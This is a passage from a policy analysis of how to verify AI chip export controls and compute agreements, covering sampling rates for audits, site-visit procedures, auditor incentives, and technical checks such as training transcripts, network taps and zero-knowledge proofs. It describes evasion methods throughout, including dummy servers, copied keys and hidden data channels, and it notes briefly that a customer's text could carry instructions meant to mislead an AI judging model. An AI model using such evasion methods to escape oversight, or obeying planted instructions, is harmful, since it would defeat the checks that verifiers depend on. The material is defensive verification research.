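Here p is the desired detection probability, H is the size of the run in operations, a is the number of operations one chip performs per day, T is the length of the run in days, and C is the number of chips the operator has. The run therefore needs a fraction H/(aTC) of the fleet. Tₘ is the monitoring period in days, and f here is the number of snapshots per day, not the violating share. The term 1 − e^(−fTₘ) is the probability that a chip used in the run saved at least one snapshot during the monitoring period, and it plays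 the same role as the sensitivity of a check.

Training Google's language model PaLM took about 2.56 × 10^24 operations. An operator could do this in 30 days with 988 H100s running at peak speed, or about 1% of a fleet of 100,000. Shavit assumes that each chip saves one snapshot every ten days on average, so a chip has a 95% chance of saving at least one in 30 days. To have a 90% chance of detecting the run, the auditor must check about 245 chips every 30 days, or 2,980 a year. Larger runs are easier to find because they need more chips. For a run of about 10^25 operations, 771 checks a year are enough, and for one of 1.27 × 10^26, 60 are enough.

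A snapshot from before a run reaches H doesn't prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped in time. Shavit therefore promises to detect only runs of at least 2H. A verifier that wants to catch runs before they reach the limit has to set H lower and check more chips.

Several operators could also split a forbidden run between them. If ten operators each have 100,000 chips and contribute 100 to the run, an auditor who makes 300 checks at one operator has a 26% chance of finding the violation. With 300 checks at all ten, the chance is about 95%. Shavit suggests treating all the world's operators as one, which is practical only for very large runs. For a run of about 10^25 operations on 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he calculates that this would take 232,000 checks a year and about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had. The number of checks grows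 as chips get faster, because the same run needs fewer chips.

### Why the published figures differ

An older and often simpler goal is to detect smuggling on the scale of a supercomputer. *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023) estimated that 5,000 inspections a year would cost less than $5 million and give more than 90% confidence that no smuggling on this scale was happening.

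Three months later, CNAS published a similar estimate and showed the calculation behind it. In a stock of 1 million chips, 10,000 smuggled chips make f 1%, so a 90% chance of detecting smuggling on that scale or larger takes 229 checks. Repeating this every six months requires about 460 checks a year, which the paper rounds to 500. For a stock of 10 million, the paper gives about 5,000 checks a year, at an estimated cost of nearly $12 million, more than twice the earlier figure. For today's total of 20.2 million chips, the same calculation gives about 9,300 checks a year.

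These estimates range from hundreds of checks a year to hundreds of thousands, largely because their authors chose different violations, deadlines and fleets. Applying their standards to the same operator with 100,000 chips makes them easier to compare:

| Source of the standard | Violation to find | Probability and deadline | Checks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 10,000 missing chips | 90% in six months | 44 chips |
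| Aarne and Grunewald | Diversion of a random chip | 95% in six months | 84 site visits |
| Shavit | Training run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations | 90% within 30 days of its end | 60 chips |
| Shavit | Training run of about 10^25 operations | 90% within 30 days of its end | 771 chips |
| Shavit | Training run of 2.56 × 10^24 operations | 90% within 30 days of its end | 2,980 chips |

The gap between 44 and 2,980 has two main causes. Finding about 1,000 chips instead of 10,000 raises the sample from 22 to 245, including the small allowance for missing snapshots. Sampling every 30 days instead of every six months raises the number of rounds from two to about twelve a year. The two standards use essentially the same formula, so the verifier has to choose between them by deciding whether it is looking for a smuggled supercomputer or a much smaller forbidden run.

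The export-control estimates are also less independent than they look, because Grunewald co-wrote both the CNAS paper and the one on private auditors, and Tim Fist worked on both of the 2023 estimates. None of the estimates has been tested in a trial that would show how often real auditors miss a diverted chip. Baker made rough calculations for compute-intensive AI development in data centres and concluded that direct inspection costs would be lower than or similar to those that states already accept for nuclear non-proliferation.

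### Dividing visits between large and small sites

A verifier with a fixed budget needs a rule for how often to visit each site, and should assume the operator knows that rule. Suppose eight of the 40 sites hold 10,000 chips each and the other 32 hold 625 each, again for a total of 100,000. The verifier can afford 42 visits every six months, the same rate per chip as Aarne and Grunewald's.

If the auditor picks all sites with equal probability, each has a 65% chance of at least one visit. If it picks them in proportion to their chips, a large site has a 99% chance and a small one 23%. An operator that needs only 600 chips would prefer the proportional rule, because it could take them from a small site. One that needs 10,000 would take them from a large site, so it would prefer the equal rule.

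Under the proportional rule, an operator gains nothing by spreading a large violation over small sites. Emptying 16 small sites also involves 10,000 chips, and the auditor has the same 99% chance of visiting at least one of them. This protection depends on one discovery exposing the whole scheme. If 16 shell companies each hold one site and the verifier can't connect them, each has only a 23% chance of being visited, and the people behind them may keep most of the chips.

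The verifier can do better by returning to the condition for deterrence. If the hardware costs nothing to defeat, the chance of escaping detection must be below F/(G + F). For visits that come at random, v times per period on average, the chance that none comes is e^(−v). Each site therefore needs at least this many expected visits:

v = ln(1 + G/F)

Suppose each diverted chip is worth $30,000 to the operator and the penalty is $100 million. The operator would gain $300 million by emptying a large site, and deterring this takes ln(4), or about 1.4, expected visits in six months. Emptying a small site would gain the operator $18.75 million, and deterring that takes 0.17 expected visits. So a large site needs about eight times as many visits as a small one, although it has 16 times as many chips. The total for all 40 sites is about 17 visits, well within the budget of 42.

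The rule also deters cheating at several sites at once. The gains add up, but the operator has to escape detection at every site, so its overall chance of escape is the product of its chances at each one. If the gains at two sites are x and y times the penalty, the rule keeps the overall chance of escape at or below 1/((1 + x)(1 + y)). Deterrence only requires it to be below 1/(1 + x + y), which is larger.

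Every site should have some chance of being visited. If the verifier ignored the 32 small sites, the operator could empty them all and gain $600 million without risk. CNAS suggests exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips as long as they remain a small part of the market. Smugglers who know about such an exemption have a reason to order eight chips at a time, although they would need 1,250 orders to collect 10,000 chips. A low but positive audit rate would be safer. The paper also suggests checking trusted cloud companies less often, which fits the formula better if those companies would lose more from being caught, since a higher F reduces the number of visits needed.

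The verifier won't know the gain precisely, but the logarithm reduces the effect of an error. If each diverted chip were worth $120,000 instead of $30,000, a large site would need about 2.6 expected visits and a small one 0.56. The total would rise from 17 to 39, so the budget of 42 would still be enough if the verifier divided it according to the higher estimate.

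## Inspecting the sites and choosing the auditors

A visit deters violations only if the auditor sees the site roughly as it is on other days. An average site in the running example has 2,500 H100s in about 313 servers of eight chips each. For as long as possible, the procedure must keep the operator from learning when the auditor is coming and which servers the auditor will open.

### Drawing the site and giving notice

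If an official picks the site, the operator can complain of harassment, and a bribed official can keep one site off the list for years. A public lottery removes both problems but lets the operator see where the auditor is going.

A cryptographic commitment avoids this problem. At the start of the year, the verifier chooses a long secret number and publishes its hash, which fixes the number without revealing it. Each week, the verifier combines the secret number with that week's national lottery result and each site's name, hashes the combination, and converts the result to a fraction between 0 and 1. A site gets a visit that week if its fraction is below a cut-off. For a site that needs 1.4 expected visits in 26 weeks, the cut-off is 1.4/26, or about 0.054.

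The verifier fixed its secret number before it knew the lottery results, so it can't steer the draw, and the operator can't predict the draw without that number. At the end of the year, the verifier publishes the number, and anyone can repeat the draws to check that it made every visit selected. The scheme's weak point is that the number could leak, since an operator that had bought it would know whether to expect a visit as soon as the lottery result came out. The verifier might then notice that missing chips at this operator's sites tend to reappear just before a visit. Using a new secret number each month would limit the damage.

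Inspectors have to tell the operator about a visit at some point. The IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice, even for inspections at random times. The United States conducts *end-use checks*, which are visits to foreign buyers of exported goods to confirm that they have the goods and use them as declared. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), a specialist first notifies the foreign government or the company, and an officer then arranges the visit with the US embassy and the host government.

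Suppose the operator has moved 1,000 of the site's 2,500 chips to a forbidden customer four hours away, and its technicians can reinstall 40 chips an hour. It can put back 800 of them before the auditor arrives if it gets 24 hours' notice, but only 80 if it gets six.

Visas, safety rules and the need for the host government's consent often make six hours' notice impossible. The verifier can compensate by sending a remote challenge to every chip at the site when it gives notice. Any chip that first replies several hours later needs an explanation. Visiting two sites on the same day also prevents the operator from showing the same chips at both. Because equipment can also leave a site, the START treaties allowed inspectors to patrol the perimeter and examine departing vehicles.

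Some operators will not let the auditor in. US officials rate a check "unverified" if the buyer refuses to cooperate or can't be found. One buyer didn't answer and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to be. The officer recommended putting it on a public list of unverified companies, but nobody nominated it for the list.

### Counting the servers and picking machines

The auditor first counts the servers and compares the halls with the floor plan. IAEA inspectors check the plans of nuclear facilities during construction and afterwards, partly to find hidden rooms. Servers can be counted twice if staff move them from a hall the auditor has finished to one the auditor hasn't reached. A numbered sticker on each counted server reveals this.

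An auditor who only counts servers could also be fooled by empty cases. IAEA inspectors tip cans of nuclear material to feel whether they are heavy enough, and a chip auditor can similarly lift a server or point a thermal camera at it. A working server blows out hot air, although a dummy with a heater inside would too.

The auditor should pick machines for closer inspection only after the count, and in front of the operator's staff. Ten-sided dice are good enough for the random draw and give neither side a reason to suspect the other's software. The auditor should draw some serial numbers from the register and ask to see those chips, which can reveal missing ones. To find unregistered chips, the auditor should also draw positions on the floor, such as the third server in rack 14, and look up their chips in the register.

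If the operator has replaced 31 of the 313 servers with dummies, a random draw of 22 servers has a 91% chance of including at least one dummy. Shavit assumes that an inspector can check about four chips per working day, so a team of three would need about two days to check one chip in each of the 22. The auditor has to keep the rest of the 22 sealed overnight.

Operators will sometimes say that a chosen machine is under repair or running a customer's confidential job. This is often true, so one such claim is little evidence of cheating. But if 1% of chips are unavailable on an ordinary day, the chance that three or more of 22 randomly chosen chips are unavailable is only about 1 in 750. The auditor can seal the unavailable machines and return later to inspect them.

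### Confirming identity

The auditor connects a laptop to each chosen server and sends the chip the same signed challenge as in the remote checks, instead of relying on the serial numbers on the labels.

A dummy can answer the challenge by forwarding it over the network to the real chip in another country. To prevent this, the auditor unplugs the server's outside connections and repeats the challenge, so that the dummy cannot forward it.

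A dummy that holds a copy of the key can still respond correctly with its cables unplugged, so the auditor also needs a test that only a fast chip can pass. At its peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, an H100 needs at least 100 seconds for 10^17 operations, and a chip a tenth as fast needs at least 1,000 seconds. The auditor could ask the chip to multiply large matrices of random numbers, because checking a product takes much less computation than producing it. After the chip returns C as the product of A and B, the auditor picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ by more than small rounding errors.

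This makes a convincing dummy expensive, because it has to contain a chip about as fast as the missing one. But this doesn't rule out a real H100 with altered circuits, which would return correct results on time.

### Seals, laboratory samples and power

The auditor then checks the seals on the chosen servers. Legitimate repairs will have broken some of them. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a site with 2,500 chips would have about 120 interruptions in three months, and some of these would require opening a server. A broken seal is suspicious if the repair log has no entry for it, or if the cameras show technicians working on other servers at the time. The operator should send the verifier a hash of the log every day, so that the operator can't add invented repairs after hearing about the visit.

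The auditor's instruments may be faulty or sabotaged. Host governments often insist on examining nuclear inspectors' equipment for spying devices, so the inspectors carry reference materials to confirm that the equipment still works afterward. A chip auditor could bring one intact seal and one that has been broken and repaired, and test the seal reader on both.

Some alterations can't be seen on site, so the auditor takes perhaps two chips away to X-ray and compare with a reference chip from the manufacturer. Both sides should sign the sealed bag, because the operator might swap the chips on the way. The operator may worry about its trade secrets, but a chip's working memory loses its contents without power, and the server's storage drives can stay at the site.

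Testing two chips per visit reveals little about any one site, but the 84 visits a year calculated earlier would yield 168 chips. If 1% of the fleet is altered and the altered chips are spread evenly, there is an 82% chance that at least one of the 168 is altered. Taking a chip apart usually destroys it. At $30,000 each, destroying two per visit would cost $60,000, or 20 times as much as the visit itself. The laboratory should therefore X-ray all the sampled chips and take apart only a few.

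The last check uses the site's electricity meter. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts. If it draws 100 when idle, starting a heavy calculation on all 2,500 chips at once should raise the site's power use by about 1.5 megawatts. If a tenth of the chips were dummies, the rise would be 150 kilowatts too small, which a meter would show. If only 25 chips were missing, the shortfall would be 15 kilowatts, which could be too small to distinguish from changes in the power used by fans and pumps. Power use well above what the registered chips could draw is a sign of unregistered ones. An operator could hide missing chips by running electric heaters, so the auditor should also take readings at individual racks.

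The test interrupts customers' work, though ten minutes on 2,500 chips costs only about $830 at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. It is much more useful for checking how many chips there are than for checking how they are used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers it difficult to distinguish kinds of work by their power consumption when the opponent is a state.

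### Visits, video and remote checks

Site visits need no new technology, so inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if operators let them in, but visits are slow and expensive.

In an *auditor-directed* video inspection, an employee carries a camera through the site while the auditor tells them where to turn, which rack to open and which server's number to read out. This prevents the operator from playing a recording. Avellar and Grunewald warn that the operator could still use AI to create a synthetic video feed. The operator could also film in somebody else's data centre.

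The auditor can make staging harder by having the employee unplug a server on camera while the verifier watches for its chips to drop out of the remote checks. An accomplice abroad could still defeat this by unplugging the real server on cue, but only if the real server's location was consistent with the delay-based check.

| Method | Cost | How an operator could stage it | How hard that is |
|---|---|---|---|
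| Site visit | About $2.50 per chip per year at the inspection rate that Aarne and Grunewald propose | Return missing chips during the notice period or build working dummies | Hard at short notice |
| Auditor-directed video | The auditor's time, without travel | Generate the video, or film at another site | Moderate, and likely to get easier as AI video improves |
| Delay-based remote check | Up to about $0.60 per chip per year for landmark servers, if they cover all 20.2 million chips | Put a copied key near the landmark | Hard for the first chip while keys stay secure, and trivial for a chip whose key is already out |

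The cheap remote check can cover every connected chip every day, whereas a visit covers one site every few months.

### How many visits governments can make today

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made 2,988 end-use checks across fiscal years 2022 and 2023, in line with the earlier figure of about 1,500 a year. It had 11 export control officers and one analyst in ten locations abroad, and two special agents travelled from the United States to cover other countries. One officer covered both Southeast Asia and Australasia, although many of the smuggling allegations involve companies in Southeast Asia.

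The figures have since improved. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, asked Congress in 2025 for money to increase the number of officers abroad from 12 to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). By July 2026, the bureau had 25 enforcement officials abroad and wanted 65, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026). The two staff counts may not include exactly the same jobs.

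Kessler also asked to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. The request for the whole bureau is $450 million, up from $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*. The bill described in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million.

Even the full request would fall well short of the number of checks needed. The officers abroad made about 88% of the 1,840 checks in 2025, or about 135 each if there were 12 of them. At that rate, 65 officials would make about 8,800 checks a year for all controlled goods, compared with the earlier estimate of 17,000 visits for the world's frontier AI chips alone.

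The bureau also doesn't reliably finish the checks it starts. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 checks on exports to China and Hong Kong that officials had approved over five years. Officials had left 99 of the checks open for months or years, and nobody had carried out 23 of those. The bureau's managers learned of this only from the auditors, partly because the case system can't send reminders. In a system with a published draw, anyone could spot a missed visit at the end of the year.

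Staff can also be reassigned to other work. RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), a partisan account of reporting by The Atlantic, says that three or four of BIS's fewer than 200 agents guarded the Commerce secretary at a time. The department acknowledged temporary assignments and cited threats against him. It is unknown whether the assignments delayed any chip cases.

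### Private auditors

Aarne and Grunewald propose that private companies fill the gap. Importers of certain goods, such as AI chips, would have to hire an auditor accredited by BIS. The importers would pay, so the number of auditors could grow with the number of chips. Candidates include the large accounting firms, testing companies such as SGS and TÜV, and new specialists.

The auditor would write an audit plan, and BIS would approve it. The plan would have to match the standard of random on-site inspections, but the auditor could propose cheaper methods. An auditor that found signs of diversion would have to report them to BIS. BIS could penalize an auditor that failed to carry out its plan.

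BIS could make the audit a condition of an export licence, or exempt a buyer from the licence if it hired an auditor. The November 2026 rule extended the licence requirements, which created more opportunities for either approach. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that three officials could set up the scheme in two to five months and that six to 14 could run it. They point to the bureau's experience of vetting foreign buyers under its validated end-user programme, but Holland & Knight report that the November 2026 rule abolished the part of that programme for data centres.

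Under this scheme, an importer that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one that finds too many problems, so the auditor has a reason to overlook them. Competition might make this worse, because an importer that wants only a certificate will choose the auditor that is cheapest or asks the fewest questions. In *Audit Mandates, Audit Firms, and Auditors*, Breuer, Le and Vetter (2023) found that mandatory financial audits created extra demand from smaller firms with little reason to want an audit, and that smaller audit firms and less experienced auditors met this demand. They warn that low-quality audits may limit what such mandates achieve.

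Aarne and Grunewald would also let manufacturers act as auditors. Nvidia, for example, knows its own chips better than anyone, but it could have a conflict of interest because it would be inspecting its customers.

### What happened when auditors stopped working for the factories

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from Gujarat, India, which required many polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 factories, about half of which kept this system.

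For the others, the researchers changed several rules together. They assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Soon after the audit, independent technical staff did "back-checks", repeating some of the measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. Independent staff took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the auditors to report honestly to the regulator.

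Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so differences between honest and dishonest firms can't explain the whole result. But the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed, because the factories in the new system received all of them. A verifier that adopted only random assignment might not get the same improvement.

The chip scheme could adopt all of these changes. Importers would pay a fee into a fund run by BIS, which would assign auditors from the accredited pool at random. By Aarne and Grunewald's estimate, the operator with 100,000 chips would pay about $250,000 a year. Repeating a fifth of the 84 visits with a different auditor would add about $50,000. The second auditor should reopen the same servers within a few days, before anyone has time to change them. Auditors would no longer compete for customers,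 but BIS could give more work to those whose findings proved accurate.

A large operator can offer much bigger bribes than a Gujarati factory. Suppose an auditor takes a bribe of B to overlook a violation and, if a back-check exposes it, loses the bribe and pays a penalty L. If there is a 20% chance of a back-check, and back-checks always expose the violation, L must be more than four times B to deter the auditor. Deterring a $1 million bribe would take a penalty above $4 million. The auditor earns only about $250,000 a year from inspecting this operator, while emptying one large site could be worth $300 million to the operator. The threat of losing the contract isn't enough, so individual auditors should also face prison.

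Random assignment also makes auditors harder to bribe. An operator that learns only a day in advance which firm will inspect it has little time to negotiate. If it tries to bribe all ten firms in the pool beforehand, and each has an independent 20% chance of reporting the attempt, there is an 89% chance that at least one will.

### Random and targeted visits

An official may have good reasons to visit a particular site, such as a tip from an employee or a gap in the remote checks. The same four economists compared officials' judgement with random selection in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), using an experiment on 960 factories in Gujarat. They raised the frequency of inspections to at least the legal minimum for a randomly chosen half of the factories, while the regulator went on choosing which of the others to inspect.

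The extra inspections didn't significantly reduce average pollution, though factories that were already close to the limit improved slightly. Inspectors were more than twice as likely to visit the treated factories and to cite them for violations, but they were no more likely to find extreme polluters or impose costly penalties.

The regulator had concentrated its own inspections on the factories it expected to be dirtiest, which could receive ten a year, while half of the factories received less than one. Using a model of how factories respond to inspections, the economists estimated that the regulator's choices cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. This estimate depends on the model because the experiment didn't replace the regulator's choices with random ones.

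The result is a reason not to rely on random visits alone, but targeting may help less with AI chips. An extremely dirty factory has trouble hiding its smoke, while an operator cheating in secret tries to make its worst site look ordinary. If a regulator visited only suspicious sites, such an operator would know to cheat at the others. The Gujarat regulator also reserved its serious penalties for extreme polluters, so moderate offenders had little to fear from a random visit. An operator that faced a $100 million penalty for any large diversion would have more to fear.

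US officials do not yet have the information they need to target checks well. CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* reported after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine that BIS analysts relied mainly on Google searches and Excel. Former officials said that a foreign military could set up a shell company in days, while exposing it could take years. The 2026 audit of checks related to Russia and Belarus found specialists still searching shipping records by hand. One looked back 12 months and another five years, and most didn't mention using the bureau's targeting guidelines.

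Almost 20% of those checks, 132 out of 676, had an unfavourable or unverified result. BIS takes this as evidence that its checks work, but without random visits for comparison, nobody can tell whether the specialists found more problems than they would have by choosing sites at random. The bureau also rejected the inspector general's recommendation to work out how many checks it needs, because it feared that staff would rush to meet a target.

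A verifier could therefore meet its announced minimum audit rate with random visits and use its remaining visits on sites it suspects. In the earlier example with eight large and 32 small sites, deterrence would take 17 of the 42 visits, leaving 25 for targeted ones. With the higher estimate of a chip's value, only three would be left. Tips and anomalies should add visits to a site, but a clean record should never reduce its random ones, since an operator might be able to make its record look clean.

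The verifier should publish the results of random and targeted visits separately. If random visits find problems at 2% of sites and targeted visits find them at 10%, the officials' judgement in choosing sites is useful. If both find problems at 2%, the money for targeted visits would be better spent on more random ones.

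## Checking what the chips computed and judging a failed check

An auditor may find every sampled chip intact and in its rack and still not know what the chips computed. Watching all the work as it happens would be impractical, and few operators would let an outsider read their customers' data or copy their models. Designs for checking computation therefore separate recording from checking. Equipment at the site records the work, or random moments of it, and makes a hash of each record for the verifier. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching records.

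Each hash is a commitment, as in the lottery for site visits. The operator keeps its data secret but can't rewrite a record after learning that the verifier has chosen it.

The operator also has to commit to its records before it knows which tests the verifier will run on them. Shavit suggests that verifiers build up a secret collection of tests, much as the IAEA keeps some of its detection methods secret. If the operator has to store the records for years, the verifier can recheck old ones with better software.

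### Weight snapshots and training transcripts

In Shavit's design, the chip itself makes the record. Every training step changes the part of the model's weights held in a chip's memory, so those weights depend on everything the run has done so far. At random moments, the firmware briefly pauses the chip, copies the weights to the operator's storage and saves a hash of them on the chip. The timing is random because the operator could otherwise swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot.

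A snapshot by itself is a long list of meaningless numbers, so the operator has to keep a *training transcript* of every run. The transcript contains the settings, the training data in the order it was used, and checkpoints, which are copies of the complete weights saved at regular intervals. For each snapshot, the operator must provide a transcript that would have produced it. This applies to small runs too, because a snapshot doesn't reveal the size of the run it came from.

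Repeating a whole run would cost as much as the original, so the verifier reruns only selected segments. It starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data listed in the transcript, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If W is the recorded checkpoint and W′ the recomputed one, the segment passes if:

‖W − W′‖ < ε

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, and ε is the tolerance. If an operator has faked 50 of a transcript's 1,000 segments, rerunning 60 at random takes 6% of the original run's compute and has about a 96% chance of including a fake. If the operator has faked only one segment, to join a forbidden run to a harmless history, the chance is 6%. Shavit would therefore let the verifier ask for the distances between neighbouring checkpoints and use them to choose which segments to rerun. The distance across a forged join would probably be unusually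 large.

The reruns take place on a *trusted cluster*, a set of chips with no outside connection and no permanent storage, which a third party or both sides together would oversee. The operator loads the data, and the cluster compares them with the hashes, reruns the segments and outputs "passed" or "failed". The cluster can then test whether the run broke a rule, such as a limit on total computation. The verifier learns the results but never receives the weights, data or settings.

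Nobody has built this system. The idea of rerunning segments comes from *proof of learning*, a method other researchers developed to show who had trained a model. Later studies found ways to fool the original version with forged transcripts. Shavit's problem is harder because the operator has a genuine transcript to work from and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than it spent on the run.

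One countermeasure is to make the operator commit to its settings and data before training starts, when it can't yet know what a later snapshot will contain. This doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of the training data through its own attempts at a task. Another countermeasure is to require every run to start from random weights that a known program generates from a short number, so that an operator can't declare one long run as several short ones.

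The snapshots also have unsolved problems. The firmware has to find the weights in memory, where different programs store them in different places, and it has to distinguish AI training from other heavy computation such as climate modelling. Until someone solves this, Shavit would exempt some chips from the logging, so the verifier would have a guarantee only for the rest.

### One record from capture to verdict

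*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a newer design for rival states that don't trust each other's hardware. It records the data entering and leaving a group of chips, so it doesn't rely on the chips' firmware. The group might contain a few hundred chips, with guards and sensors to ensure that data passes only through monitored cables.

Suppose a customer sends a question to a model running on one of these groups. A *network tap*, a device that copies all traffic on a cable, captures the question and the answer. The tap hashes the traffic in small batches, without identifying where one request ends and the next begins. It has fixed circuits instead of software, so an attacker has no program to change.

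The hashes leave through an optical fibre that delivers the same signal to both sides. The operator recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the verifier's tap has sent nothing else. A dishonest verifier could still use the tap to hide information in the timing or colour of the light, so the operator's equipment converts the signal to electricity and back before it leaves the site. The verifier compares the signal before and after this conversion.

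The operator stores the traffic and keeps a *manifest*, a list matching the hashes to the jobs it says it ran. Three weeks later, the verifier draws one of the hashes from the customer's request. It sends the hash as a challenge over a one-way link to the *auditing environment*, a sealed and guarded set of computers at the operator's site. The environment contains at least three separate systems from different supply chains. The operator, the verifier and a third party each trust a different one.

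The operator then supplies the traffic, the manifest entry and the details needed to repeat the calculation. Each system checks the traffic against the hash, reassembles the question and answer, and reruns the declared model on the question. It can give the heavy computation to an ordinary, untrusted AI chip, as long as it withholds the recorded answer so that a rigged chip has to do the calculation instead of copying the answer.

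If the rerun matches, software checks whether the model is on the approved list and whether the customer used it for something forbidden. Checking for forbidden use needs judgement, so an AI model might have to read the exchange, and the customer's text could contain instructions designed to mislead it. The environment releases a verdict only if all three systems agree on it. For a compliant record, the verifier may receive only the hash it asked about.

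The check can fail at three points. If the operator can't produce traffic that matches the hash, it has failed the check outright. If the rerun gives a different answer, the cause may be a false declaration by the operator or a technical fault. If the three systems disagree, no verdict is released, and the two sides have to investigate the disagreement.

### What the taps miss, and what exists today

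A tap records only what crosses the boundary, so the chips could do forbidden work between messages. The instructions for that work must still get in and the results must get out, but an operator might smuggle them past the tap by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya considers it much easier to keep such hidden channels below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, copying out an 810-gigabyte model would take about 200 years, but the channel could still carry nearly 11 megabytes a day, enough for thousands of pages of text.

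The verifier can also look for computing time that the declared work doesn't account for. In one approach Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier adds up the declared work and compares the total with an estimate based on power meters and other sensors. Cankaya suggests filling a group's spare memory with random data and asking for pieces of it at short notice. A chip that had used the memory for something else would have to fetch the data from farther away, so it would answer late. Filling a whole group's working memory would interrupt normal work for tens of minutes, and nobody has shown that such a test can tell one server's memory from another's over a network.

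Training is harder to monitor than answering customers' queries, because the chips exchange far more data. The verifier would have to put the boundary around the whole training cluster or sample the traffic on its fastest internal links. Engineers are still testing whether taps can work at those speeds.

Several of the parts already exist. Stock exchanges and telephone companies use network taps, and Deutsche Börse installed 60 devices in Frankfurt to record trading traffic. For nuclear arms control, researchers have built closed systems that analyse a warhead's radiation and show inspectors only a yes-or-no result. A team at Rice University built a device that removes hidden messages from network traffic, but it runs on a programmable switch. An agreement between rivals would probably need fixed circuits, which nobody has made yet. The complete system exists only as a working draft. Cankaya's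 open questions include how to install and power the equipment without giving either side a way to break in.

### Replacing the rerun with a proof

With a sealed room, the operator still has to let the verifier's computers handle its secrets. A *zero-knowledge proof* would avoid this. The operator's own computers would produce a file showing that a calculation on the committed data gave the declared result, and the verifier could check the file without seeing the data.

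Such proofs take a lot of computing, but the verifier needs them only for a sample. Cankaya bases an estimate of the computing required on zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). At that speed, one chip can produce about 108 proofs a day. If the operator with 100,000 chips had falsified 0.1% of its records, the verifier would need 2,994 proofs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. 28 chips could produce that many in a day.

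For a model 100 times larger, the same audit would take about 280 chips if the computing required keeps growing with the square root of the model's size. That is still less than 0.3% of the fleet, but nobody has measured the computing required at that size. Systems like zkLLM also reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers. They convert the model's calculations to whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a close approximation of what the chip computed.

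*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that proving a whole training run with existing methods would multiply its cost by about 500,000. The paper proposes proving only sampled steps. The operator would repeat a chosen step on its own chips, then prove that randomly selected numbers in the result are correct down to the rounding. Checking 4,605 numbers would almost certainly reveal an error that affects 1% of the numbers in the result, but would reveal one that affects 0.01% only 37% of the time, so a sparse alteration could go undetected.

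Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add 2% to 10% to the operator's training costs, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run, and that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years. Both figures are speculative. Nobody has yet produced such a proof, even for a million-parameter model, for backpropagation (the calculation that determines how to adjust the weights) in the chips' own arithmetic. They concede that a fundamental obstacle there would force them to rethink the design.

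The proposal doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that use only part of their network for each token. Much of today's most advanced work involves at least one of these. The proposal also needs a network tap or a similar independent source of evidence, because an operator could otherwise commit to a consistent set of records for a training run that never took place. For the next few years, a verifier would have to rely mainly on reruns.

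### Why an honest rerun may not match

Computers round their results, so the order of a calculation matters. In the common 32-bit format, which keeps about seven significant digits, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because rounding drops the 1. Subtracting before adding gives 1. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on which part of the chip finishes first or how many requests it processes together. A tiny difference can change one word of an answer, which can then change everything after it. In training, the differences grow from step to step.

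To set a tolerance, the verifier can rerun many honest segments on the relevant hardware and measure the distances between the results. Suppose these distances follow a bell curve with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. A tolerance of 13.1 would fail about 1 in 1,000 honest segments. If forged segments had an average distance of 12 and the same spread, 86% of them would pass. Lowering the tolerance to 12 would catch half of the forgeries but fail 2.3% of the honest segments. Shorter segments leave less time for differences to build up, but each rerun covers less of the training.

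An operator can also use the tolerance to hide data or work. If the check accepts either of two words at 1% of the positions in an answer, each choice can carry one hidden bit. A billion words a day would then carry 1.25 megabytes of hidden data past the tap in readable answers. The operator might also process 64 requests together and declare only 60. The four extra requests could slightly change the rounding in the other answers, but a loose tolerance would hide the difference.

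Cankaya would remove the tolerance by recording everything that affects the rounding, including the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the chips divided the work, and how many requests they processed together. Only the number of requests processed together changes during normal operation, so each record needs just one extra number. Cankaya has exactly reproduced the chip's results for a small model with 4 billion parameters, using an emulator not yet optimized for speed.

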